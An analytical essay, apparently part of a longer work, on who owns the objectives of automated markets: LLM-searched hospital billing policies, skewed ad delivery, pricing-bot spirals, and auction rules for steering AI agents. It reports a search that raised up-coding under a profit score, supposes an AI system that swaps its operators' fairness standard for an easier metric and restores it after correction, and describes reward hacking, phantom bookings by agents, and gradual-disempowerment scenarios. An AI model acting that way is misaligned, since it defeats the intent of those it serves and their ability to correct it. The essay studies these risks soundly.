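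The search started from nine policies. A language model proposed edits to the code, the simulator ran each new version, and the program kept the versions with the best scores. The model could change only approved fields, which excluded the audits, the penalties, the simulated patients and the way the simulator calculated results. The researchers ran the search for three objectives: patients' welfare, profit, and a mixture of funds and reputation. The mixed objective subtracted penalties for turning away urgent patients, up-coding, insolvency, long waits and putting off complex cases.

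| Objective | Policy | Patients turned away | Up-coding | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Starting policy | 6.8% | 76% | 7,288 |
| Profit | After the search | 6.8% | 81% | 7,354 |
| Mixed | Best starting policy | 5.8% | 0% | 5,446 |
| Mixed | After the search | 3.3% | 0% | 5,481 |

Compared with the profit-seeking policy, the mixed search eliminated up-coding, halved rejections and kept most of the funds, as Wang and colleagues emphasise. But the best starting policy had no up-coding either, so the main gain from the search was that fewer patients were turned away. When the search started from only a neutral policy, it found no improvement. Wang and colleagues present the work as a feasibility demonstration, in a simulator that they have not fitted to any real hospital.

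The final mixed policy also includes a term that subtracts 100 from the appeal of any billing code that overstates a patient's complexity by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This term is part of the rule the simulated coder uses to choose codes, which the language model could edit. The audits and penalties she faced stayed the same, so the program in effect rewrote the coder instead of giving her a better reason to be honest. Gode and Sunder's ban on loss-making trades raised a similar problem. A hospital could build such a limit into its billing software, but if people choose the codes, it would still have to get them to comply.

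### When the measure misses what people meant

Wang and colleagues deliberately left the safety penalties out of the profit search to see what would happen. If a hospital left them out by mistake, writing "profit" when it meant profit from treating patients properly, the search would increase funds by about 1 per cent and up-coding from 76 to 81 per cent.

The mixed search suggests that the AI system had no goal of its own. With a different score and penalties for up-coding, the same method produced a policy without up-coding. In both cases, the search optimized the written score rather than what the hospital intended. The finished policy has no goal either, since it is a few lines of code that apply the same formulas every day.

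Neander's and Millikan's accounts of function differ here. If the hospital wanted honest profit, the up-coding is a malfunction on Neander's account. But the search kept the terms that encouraged up-coding because they raised funds, so on Millikan's account the function of those terms is to raise funds.

Each account is right about something different. Millikan's explains why the terms are there, which an engineer needs to know to remove them. But the objective still belongs to the hospital, which wrote the score, can rewrite it, and has to answer to patients and insurers. The hospital's mistake only makes the outcome unintended. If it sees the up-coding in its billing records and keeps the policy for the revenue, it can no longer call the up-coding unintended.

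### When the system revises the rules

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of personal AI agents on many devices that find one another, agree terms and carry out tasks together. The tasks vary too much for anyone to write suitable rules for all of them in advance, so a language model would draft rules for cooperation as they were needed. Other agents would look for ways to exploit each draft, and the model would revise it using a written explanation of each failure. The paper includes a game model, a design and an evaluation plan for this part of the network, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet run a trial of it.

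The proposed system would change rules faster than any commission or board, but people would still set the standards it uses to judge them. Those standards are that the rules should give agents reasons to be honest, make taking part worthwhile and withstand attacks. The system is similar to a marketplace whose software resets prices to meet a target the company chose.

Ownership would change only if the system could also revise the standards for judging rules. Suppose its operators tell it to keep cooperation fair, but it begins to judge rules by how many tasks agents complete, because that is easier to count. It then rewrites the rules to increase that number. Each version might look reasonable, so the change would show up only in the history of revisions. If the operators reinstated fairness and the system went back to counting tasks, it would be setting, changing and restoring an objective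 of its own, which neither Facebook's ranking program nor RegretNet's training did.

The AI system still couldn't answer for the objective in a way that would help someone it had harmed. Whoever put it in charge would have to do that, but a network spread over thousands of private devices may have no such person. Zhang and colleagues propose tying each agent's identity to its code and to a responsible user. That link would help a victim trace an agent that cheated, but it wouldn't identify anyone responsible for a bad rule that every agent had followed.

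### Reading the rules and understanding them

People who favour mechanisms written as code argue that it keeps people in charge, because an official can read a rule before approving it, see what it rewards and strike out a line. Wang and colleagues require code for hospital mechanisms and exclude neural networks for this reason. Their results support the argument, because anyone who reads the final policy can find the term that subtracts 100 and ask whether a real hospital could use it. The same trick would have been very hard to notice in a neural network.

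People can read a rule without understanding its effects. The profit-seeking policy gives the audit penalty a weight of 1.14 and the coder's ethical reluctance a weight of 1.16. Nobody could tell from those figures that the coder would up-code 81 per cent of cases, because that also depends on the patients, the payments and the other terms.

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, provide a cleaner example. They studied a simple mechanism for Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem of one seller and one buyer, in which a coin toss decides who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code, to search for the sellers' values that would make the mechanism perform worst. It found a case in which the mechanism realises only about 48 per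 cent of the possible gains from trade, slightly less than in the worst case known before. Exact arithmetic confirms the figure for a rounded version of the case. The code is short, but it contains a sine wave that human theorists might well have overlooked. Anyone can check that the sine wave lowers the mechanism's performance, but the check doesn't explain why it does.

The opposite view is that nobody owns a mechanism's objective if nobody understands the mechanism. An owner must be able to change the objective and restore it when the market drifts from it, and someone who can't tell what the mechanism is doing can do neither. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the weaker claim that opaque auctions are hard to trust and audit.

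One group of researchers tries to make a trained neural auction easier to understand without retraining it. The network they study represents each pairing of a bidder and an item with 64 numbers. They train a second network to express those numbers through a set of 512 features, of which at most 32 are active for any pair. Each feature has a description of when it should be active and which result it should affect, such as revenue or the winner's profit. They test the description on auctions that were not used to write it, then switch the feature off, halve it and double it to see whether the result changes as predicted. They report that the features that pass can help explain why bidders have an incentive to lie and why particular auctions turned out as they did.

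An opaque mechanism's objective still has an owner, because people can understand and choose the objective without understanding the rules. Nobody can read RegretNet's weights, yet its objective can be written in one line. Its owners can measure revenue and regret, and if either is poor they can retrain the network or go back to a second-price auction. Amazon says it can't predict its reserve prices, but it can still decide what they are for. Owners who can't read the rules do have less control, especially over effects that nobody measures.

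The position is worse when the objective itself is opaque. Koster and colleagues' learned rule is easy to read, because a chart can show how it divides the fund for any combination of contributions. Its objective is harder to inspect, because the rule was trained to win votes from neural networks that imitate human voters. If those networks had copied people badly, the rule would have been designed for preferences people don't have, and reading it would not have revealed the mistake. Koster and colleagues guarded against this by asking thousands of real people to vote.

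## Outcomes that no designer chose

Even when everyone can read a market's objective, its rules may consistently produce a result that nobody asked for. Suppose an employer and a shop compete to show ads on a social network, which shows each viewer the higher bidder's ad and charges that bidder the other's bid. The employer has engineering jobs to fill and bids 1.0 for every viewer. The shop sells mostly to women, so it bids 1.5 for women and 0.8 for men. The shop wins all the women and the employer wins all the men at 0.8 each, so the job ad reaches only men even though the employer bid the same amount for women.

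The shop wanted women to see its ad and had no opinion about who should see job ads. The network wanted revenue. The auction worked as it should, giving each viewer to the advertiser who would pay most, and its rules did not mention men or women. The employer could also win the women by bidding 1.6, but it would pay 1.5 for each. With a budget of 80, it could reach 100 men, or about 35 men and 35 women.

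### A science ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, report a field test much like this. A small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The site targeted men and women over 18 and set the same maximum bid for both, initially $0.20 a click. The researchers later ran similar ads on three other platforms in the United States.

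| Platform | Times women saw the ad | Times men saw the ad | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 1,983,915 | 2,531,798 | 44% |
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 41% |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 14% |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | 44% |

On Facebook the gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw the ad 45 per cent more often than women. Women who saw the ad there were more likely than men to click on it (0.167 per cent of the time, against 0.131), which suggests that the software had not simply learned that women were less interested. Women also made up most of Facebook's active users, so the gap was not due to a shortage of women. The gap in the number of people reached did not depend on how a country scored on girls' schooling, women's employment or an index of equality between the sexes.

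Prices are a better explanation. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents, and the difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. One possible reason is that women who click on ads are more likely than men to put something in their basket, as they were at a separate online retailer. The careers website paid 12 cents a click for both men and women, which is what one would expect if, like the employer, it had lost the auctions for the women who were more expensive to reach.

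Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive. They tested one ad, didn't assign viewers at random and couldn't see other advertisers' bids. On Instagram men clicked more often, so prices may not be the full explanation there. But in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said the same problem would affect ads for housing, insurance or shoes.

The researchers also tried to correct the imbalance by running one campaign for women and another for men. Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination policy, which cites federal law, doesn't let employers exclude either sex.

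### Lumberjacks and cashiers

Rival bids are only one cause of skewed delivery. Facebook also predicts how relevant an ad is to each viewer and favours the ads it expects to do well. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to separate the two causes.

They first ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience went from over 55 per cent men at very low budgets to under 45 per cent at high ones, which supports Lambrecht and Tucker's account. They then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ad. Ads for lumber jobs reached audiences that were up to 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audiences for supermarket cashier ads were up to 85 per cent women, and those for taxi driver ads were up to 75 per cent Black. All these ads ran at the same time and faced the same competition,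 so other advertisers' bids can't explain the differences.

Another experiment indicates that Facebook's software was sorting people before they could react to an ad. The researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw a white square. When the ads targeted all American adults, the audience was still about 60 per cent men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 per cent men for the "female" ones.

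Ali and colleagues don't claim that typical job ads are this skewed. Still, their results change the question of whose aim the skew reflects. In the example of the employer and the shop, the network only passed on the shop's preferences, but here the network's own software steered the lumber ads toward men.

### A target set by the Justice Department

When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company said there was no evidence that its delivery system played a part in discrimination. The Justice Department took up the case and settled it in June 2022 with Meta, as Facebook's owner was by then called. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the most the law then allowed, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. The department's *Justice Department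 and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* adds that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all recent ad views among the advertiser's target audience. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women should each get 50 per cent of the views but men get 40 and women 60, the variance is ½(10 + 10) = 10 per cent. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular viewers. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep variance within 10 per cent by sex for 91.7 per cent of ads and by estimated race for 81 per cent.

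The bidding software doesn't receive a viewer's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) remarks that, if the system works, the effect is the same as if it received them.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf, hair products and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 tests without the system, but with it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15.

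However, the ads reached about 10 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a given number cost 12 per cent more. In four of six tests with the hair ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. The settlement allows this because it sets no minimum audience. It also measures balance by views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced.

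Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no agreed legal targets. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without the system. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that balance was mainly the Justice Department's objective and that Meta pursued it hardest where it had legal targets to meet.

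Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, much as Lambrecht and Tucker had wanted to do. This reached more people in every group for less money than Meta's system did, so the extra cost was avoidable. *Into the Unknown* (2026) presents budget splitting as an alternative that advertisers could use themselves, since they can't control Meta's system, which covers only Meta's platforms.

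### A $23 million textbook and a crash that lasted minutes

Skewed delivery went on for years, but automated markets also produce unwanted results that end as soon as somebody notices. In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen recalls in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54 and the two new ones at $1,730,045.91.

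Both sellers of new copies used programs to set their prices. One, profnath, charged 99.83 per cent of its rival's price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The other, bordeebook, charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. Each time both programs ran, the price rose by a factor of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Ten rounds were enough to raise bordeebook's price from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then profnath noticed and cut its price.

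Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one. Such rules were common. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) describes software that let sellers stay, for example, $1 below their rivals.

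The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was also brief but affected far more people. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a report US regulators published that autumn, one large investor was using a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased trading volume, so the program sold faster. The fall in futures stopped after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

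### Four rules for attributing an aim

There are at least four ways to decide whether a result like these was somebody's aim, and they disagree.

| An outcome is an aim if... | Job ads that reach mostly men | A $23.7 million textbook |
|---|---|---|
| the designer intended it | No | No |
| the operator knew about it and kept it | Arguably yes, from 2019 | No, since a seller stepped in |
| it explains why the rule survives retuning | No for rival bids, partly for relevance scores | No |
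| the system does it | Yes | Yes for the two programs, no if the sellers are part of the system |

Judging a system's aim by its designer's intention, as Neander's account of function would, gives sensible answers in both cases, since nobody set out to hide engineering jobs from women or to set a textbook's price as high as a mansion's. But this rule makes ignorance too useful, because a company could avoid ever being said to aim at a profitable side effect by not looking for it.

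Testing what the operator knew and kept closes that loophole. Facebook could read Ali and colleagues' results in 2019, and its delivery system was still the subject of a lawsuit three years later. But people often accept effects they don't want. A dentist gives an injection knowing it will hurt, but she would be glad if it didn't. Facebook's knowledge shows that it tolerated the skew, and perhaps that it cared too little. To show that it wanted the skew, we would need evidence that it would have been sorry to lose it.

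One can follow Millikan's account and ask why a rule survives retuning. An auction that sells to the highest bidder survives because it makes money, and the network would make no less if men and women cost the same to reach. Any skew that comes from rival bids is therefore a by-product. Relevance scores, however, survive because they predict clicks, and sending lumber ads to men is part of how they do so. Here, sorting by sex is a means to the company's end, though not the end itself. In the textbook case, Eisen reported that when profnath cut its price to $106.23, bordeebook moved its own to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Bordeebook kept its markup rule after the fiasco, presumably because the rule was usually profitable.

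Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who worked in cybernetics, held that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose was something it constantly failed to do. This is an excellent reply to excuses. If a company says every year that its job ads are for everyone, while its software shows them mostly to men, it ought to be judged by who sees the ads.

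Beer's rule is a poor way to identify an aim, however, because every system does many things. Facebook's auction also shows more ads to people who can't sleep, and nobody thinks that insomnia is its purpose. Beer's word "constantly" excludes the flash crash, but it doesn't exclude the textbook's price increases, because the two repricing programs would raise the price by 27 per cent in every round for as long as they ran. The rule gives the right answer about the textbook only if the system includes the sellers, who stopped the increases.

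Another way to test whether an outcome is a target is to remove its cause and see whether anything restores it. If shoppers' habits changed and the shop bid 0.8 for everyone, the employer's ad would reach women as well as men, and nothing in the auction would act to keep women away, so the imbalance was never a target. Meta's Variance Reduction System does react when the balance slips, so balance is a target of that system.

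### When competition does the pushing

Some writers on AI risk think that a whole economy could move steadily towards a goal that none of its members has. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead along the way, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

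Critch's main example is a story about companies that adopt software to manage their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade more and more with one another, too fast for governments or their own boards to follow, and eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. He also tells versions in which engineers are replaced before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, and they end the same way. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps the world on this course.

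Critch avoids calling such a process an agent because he thinks the term would cause more confusion than it is worth. He is concerned with where to intervene. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one walker, and changing the terms of competition may likewise work better than fixing one company's AI. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea and posts as tkgilbert, says that roles and market structure, such as monopoly or regulation, explain such outcomes better than the actions of particular firms do.

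The skewed job ads fit part of this description. If the shop goes bankrupt, another will probably bid just as much for women, so it matters little which shop does it. But the walkers would find a way round a closed road, whereas the ad auction wouldn't exclude women in some other way if the price of reaching them fell. The auction reliably sends viewers to the highest bidder, but who misses the job ads depends on current prices.

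Critics object that Critch's story leaves out a step. Competition forces companies to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. If each company's software served its shareholders, it would spend some of that wealth on keeping them fed. So either the software has the wrong goal, in which case some agent does have a bad goal, or the companies failed to reach a bargain that would have suited them all.

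A defender can accept the second possibility. Suppose every board would like to review its software's decisions, but reviews take a week and rivals don't wait. Each board gives up a little control to avoid losing business. They all regret the result, but software that obeys its own board perfectly won't prevent it. This seems to me a good reply as far as it goes, although it turns a mysterious process into a familiar collective action problem. It also leaves open how much a company would lose by keeping the reviews. If the loss is small, the pressure is weak, and Critch's story doesn't include an estimate of the loss.

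Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, that need weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Change in one area can also speed up change in the others, as when companies that employ few people use their money to influence the law.

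Governments that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since political scientists have long suspected that rulers listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway, the standard counterexample, had a working democracy before it found oil and has kept it. People would also still own the companies and have votes, and they could use AI systems themselves to anticipate the danger. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these powers may stop working once nobody depends on the people who hold them. We can only guess how fast that could happen, but Norway's experience suggests that it matters whether the institutions are in place first.

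### Who answers for an unintended result

American employment law can hold an employer responsible for a result it did not intend. Lambrecht and Tucker explain that disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of, for example, her sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but particularly harms one group, and it requires no intent to discriminate. When they wrote, it was unsettled how this applied to targeted ads.

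Outside the law, too, it seems fair to ask who could have foreseen a result and changed it at a reasonable cost. The employer in the example could reach women by paying nearly twice as much for each, if the network allowed a separate campaign. The shop could help only by giving up customers, and another shop would probably take them. The network could see the imbalance across all its ads and adjust its software, so it was the most responsible. Meta's case shows that the network could also pass the cost on to advertisers.

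Thus only the shop's aim had anything to do with women in particular, yet the shop bears little of the blame. The network bears most of it, though it wasn't aiming for that result. In the flash crash, the investor chose a program that ignored prices, but only regulators and exchanges could protect the whole market, and they later introduced limits that pause trading when a share's price moves too far. No single company in Critch's story could stop the race by slowing down. Responsibility there would fall mainly on governments, because only they could set terms for all the companies at once, even though no government aimed for the outcome.

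## Market rules as a way to steer populations of AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people, and they increasingly deal with one another. Some researchers want to govern them with market rules, much as a government can set terms for rival companies. Each agent would keep its own task, and the rules would make the combined result acceptable without anyone having to build a collective mind or give the agents a common purpose.

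Getting each agent to behave well alone may not be enough. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three rival booking systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom reservations to get tables for their users. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people go without dinner, although every program did what its owner asked. Requiring a deposit for each booking, forfeited if nobody came, would probably fill the tables again without changing any program's goal.

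### One price for a whole campus

Suppose a university's power line can carry 8 units in the early evening, and separate agents manage the laboratories, the library and the car chargers. The laboratories could use 4 units, worth $9 each, and the library could use 3, worth $5 each. The car chargers could use 5, one worth $3 because a van leaves tonight and the others worth $1 each. Together they would draw 12 units and overload the line. If the university charges $2 a unit, the laboratories buy 4, the library buys 3 and the chargers buy 1. The power goes to its most valuable uses, and no agent needs to know the limit or what the others are doing.

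Prices can also coordinate work that passes from one agent to the next. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) examines a market in which each agent buys an unfinished job in a second-price auction, does its part and sells the job on. Suppose a customer will pay $10 for a checked translation. Checking costs $2, so two identical checkers each bid $8 for the draft, and the translator receives $8. Drafting costs $3, so translators will pay up to $5 for the job. The price at the first step therefore reflects what the customer will pay at the end. In 2020 Chang and colleagues showed that under such rules the best plan for the whole job is an equilibrium among agents that consider only their profit on the current trade.

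Their result depends on the checkers being identical. If the runner-up would pay only $4, the translator gets $4 for a draft worth $8. A translator with costs of $5 would then refuse the job, although the finished work would be worth $3 more than it cost. Real language models differ, so the 2026 work aims to test how well the method performs when they do.

### Economies that somebody plans, and economies that just appear

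In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider the proposal at the scale of a whole economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Such an economy may be intentional or may emerge as people adopt agents for their own reasons. It is more or less permeable depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. The team thinks the world is heading for a vast, highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned.

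Agents seem to need little encouragement to start a market. In experiments from *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things, exchanged resources, helped one another temporarily and negotiated over opportunities.

Whether anyone owns an agent economy's objective depends partly on how the economy began. Hayek's answer suits an economy that emerges without design, since it has effects but nobody chose an objective for it. In an intentional economy, somebody wrote the rules and may have wanted something from them. But even that person has limited control over how permeable the economy is, because that depends on what everybody else connects to the market. A crash like that of May 2010 could spread from a permeable agent economy to people's savings. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate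 currency for agents as a partial buffer, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money. They also say that a perfectly sealed economy would be useless, because no person could benefit from it.

They would also use auctions to settle conflicts between users. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, each user would receive the same amount of the agents' currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time and data. The division is fair by Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

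Suppose Ana and Ben each enter an auction with 100 tokens. If Ana's agent wants computing time and Ben's wants data, each can buy what it needs and neither user envies the other. If both want computing time, Ben's agent may bid more cleverly and get seven hours while Ana's gets three. Ana would then prefer Ben's share, even though they started with equal tokens. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may still win more, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one.

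### Mission economies

Tomašev and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is the "mission economy", an idea they take from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. A society agrees on a goal, such as limiting climate change or preparing for pandemics, and shapes markets so that people profit by contributing to it. In their version, AI agents would earn currency for their contributions, and software would check the work and pay for it automatically. They conjecture that agents may be easier to steer this way than people, whose motives are more complicated.

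Missions have a mixed record in human societies. Tomašev and colleagues report five criticisms by Kirchherr and others, including that missions oversimplify problems, favour top-down government and pick winners in advance. Progress on one mission can also harm another, as when an environmental goal slows growth in poor countries.

Agents add the problem of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Suppose the university wants to reduce its evening peak every year, and pays each agent for every unit of energy its building uses below last week's level. An agent can run the library's heating at full power one week and be paid a large sum for turning it down the next. The university could instead pay for reductions below a fixed level, but then it has to decide how much each building ought to use, which it hoped to learn from the market.

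The mission also differs from the limit of 8 units, which works like a cap on emissions. A mission that pays for every further reduction gives the market a total to maximise, so every other use of power has to compete with that payment.

Tomašev and colleagues want small trials first, on tasks such as running a campus's energy grid or sharing water among farms. *Diagon* (2026) introduces a testbed in which agents do the work and make the economic decisions. Researchers can change the market's rules and compare designs before anyone depends on them.

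### Rules for participants that can be copied

Even a small trial needs to establish who its participants are, and AI agents do not yet have an equivalent of legal identity. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that human markets depend on legal identity, which states had to invent. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and Athens required citizens to register in their villages before they could own land or use the courts.

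One solution is to register every agent to a person or company responsible for all its actions. Hadfield and Koh think this would strain existing law, which rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control. Someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee little of what it will do. Another solution is to make agents legal persons, as companies are. They would then need their own assets, which a court could seize.

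Copying makes both solutions harder. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that familiar institutions assume a provider whose mind is private, who has to learn skills and who remains one person. A program's skill can be copied without copying its bank account or its contracts. To show that the rules then have to define what a copy is, the paper simulates sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning programs, serving eight customers with 64 tasks.

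| What the rules say a copy is | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent supplier | The supplier that takes the task | That supplier | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | A temporary worker with no account | The owner of the skill | 24 |
| A successor of the original provider | The original and its copies jointly | Whichever of them does the work | 40 |

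The three simulations planned the same routes in the same order and finished each task at the same time. They differed only in who took part, who owed what and who got paid, so the physical facts don't settle those questions. If the university's auction gave each participant an equal budget, one simulation's rules would give an agent's copies their own budgets and another's would not. Every task succeeded, so the simulations don't show what would happen if a copy failed to do work that its whole family owed. They also didn't test incentives.

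### How language models bid

A market can steer agents only if they respond to its rules roughly as its designer expects. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; updated September 2026) tested this in seven auction formats. Three copies of a language model bid against one another. Each knew either the item's value to it or only an estimate of that value, and was told to maximise its expected profit. The researchers compared the bids of five models with human bids, which they reconstructed from the results of published experiments.

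Their measure is the average gap between actual bids and the bids that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. With three bidders, someone who values an item at $30 should bid $30 in a second-price auction and $20 in a first-price one. The table covers four of the formats. In the last two columns, a bidder with a high value can expect her rivals to have high values too.

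| Bidders | First-price, sealed | Second-price, sealed | Second-price, sealed, related values | Open, rising price, related values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.1 | – |

A dash means the model made fewer than ten usable bids. GPT-5-mini made none because it stated the best strategy for the rising-price auction instead of going through the price steps.

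Shah and colleagues studied whether language models can stand in for people when a designer compares auctions. They conclude that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini can help show which of two formats people will find harder, but not how large people's mistakes will be or in which direction. People in second-price auctions mostly bid too much, while about four in five of GPT-4o's mistaken bids were too low.

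When market rules are used to steer AI agents, it matters less whether the agents behave like people than whether they follow their incentives. GPT-5-mini followed them almost perfectly in sealed auctions where it knew what the item was worth to it. When the item had the same value for every bidder and each had only a rough estimate of it, the model's bids were off by 30 per cent under first-price rules and 15 per cent under second-price rules. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was off by about half the recommended bid even when its best strategy was to bid honestly. All five models are more than a year old, and stronger ones may do better, but an open market would also admit weak and cheap ones.

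The models did respond to changes in the rules. Shah and colleagues also ran an auction like eBay's. When it closed at a fixed time, GPT-4o placed 63 per cent of the decisive bids in the last period. When a late bid extended the auction, the figure fell to 7 per cent. People showed the same pattern on eBay and in early Amazon auctions.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two small Llama models, 30 times in each condition. In one task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. One agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each agent takes all of its preferred good, the total value is 400, the highest possible. An even split gives 300, or 75 per cent of that. When the agents negotiated in ordinary conversation, their agreements averaged 75 per cent of the highest possible value with one model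 and 76 per cent with the other. When they had to use a fixed format for offers and replies, the averages were 76 and 84 per cent. A program that checked each message against the rules made the results more consistent but barely changed the averages.

In the other task, three agents bid in a VCG auction for one item, with values such as 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the item always went to the agent that valued it most. But the winner bid its exact value in all 30 auctions with one model and in only one of 30 with the other.

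Albayaydh and Zhao call this their sharpest finding, and they are right that someone who checked only the allocation would have missed the difference. But it is weaker evidence of bad strategy than it looks. The less exact model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and if the runner-up bid 65, any of them would have won at the same price of 65. Closer values, such as 88 and 90, would have made a better test. Both models also come from the same family. A third task, in which three agents divided up five jobs, succeeded only once in 24 attempts, perhaps because of how the researchers set it up.

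Neither study gives good reason to assume that any given agent will respond to incentives as the theory predicts. The language models in Struski and colleagues' double auctions missed many worthwhile trades by haggling. Designers can still improve how they present the rules. Shah and colleagues told bidders in a sealed second-price auction to treat their bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising auction. GPT-4o and Claude then bid more honestly, while Gemini, which was already close to honest, did not improve. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examines many such changes in wording, including calling the winner's payment a "price to win" set by the other bids.

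### Agents without a fixed value

Incentive compatibility assumes that participants have preferences to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that language-model agents break this assumption because what they value depends on their prompt, and claims to prove that VCG can't guarantee honesty for such agents whatever payments it uses. Suppose an agent values an early delivery slot at $8 when its prompt mentions a deadline and at $5 when its prompt mentions a budget. If the best rival bid is $6, an honest bid under the first prompt wins the slot for $6, which is a $2 gain by the first valuation but a $1 loss by the second.

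Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as consistently as economics textbooks assume consumers do, but also work that questions whether the models' preferences are stable. They add that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

One reply is that the agent's user has a value even if the agent does not. If an early delivery is worth $7 to Ana, both prompts misrepresent her, and the problem is how the agent learned what she wants. VCG still gives Ana a reason to want an agent that reports $7. The theory therefore still applies to agents with a clear principal, although a market full of agents that misjudge their users will produce poor results even if its rules make them report honestly. This reply doesn't cover an agent that has no user, or whose user told it only to make money.

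VCG also has an advantage over haggling here. Hadfield and Koh describe owners who choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain. Each owner gains by choosing an agent more stubborn than she is, but if every owner does so, worthwhile deals fail. In a second-price auction, Ana gains nothing by giving her agent a false value.

### One bidder or fifty

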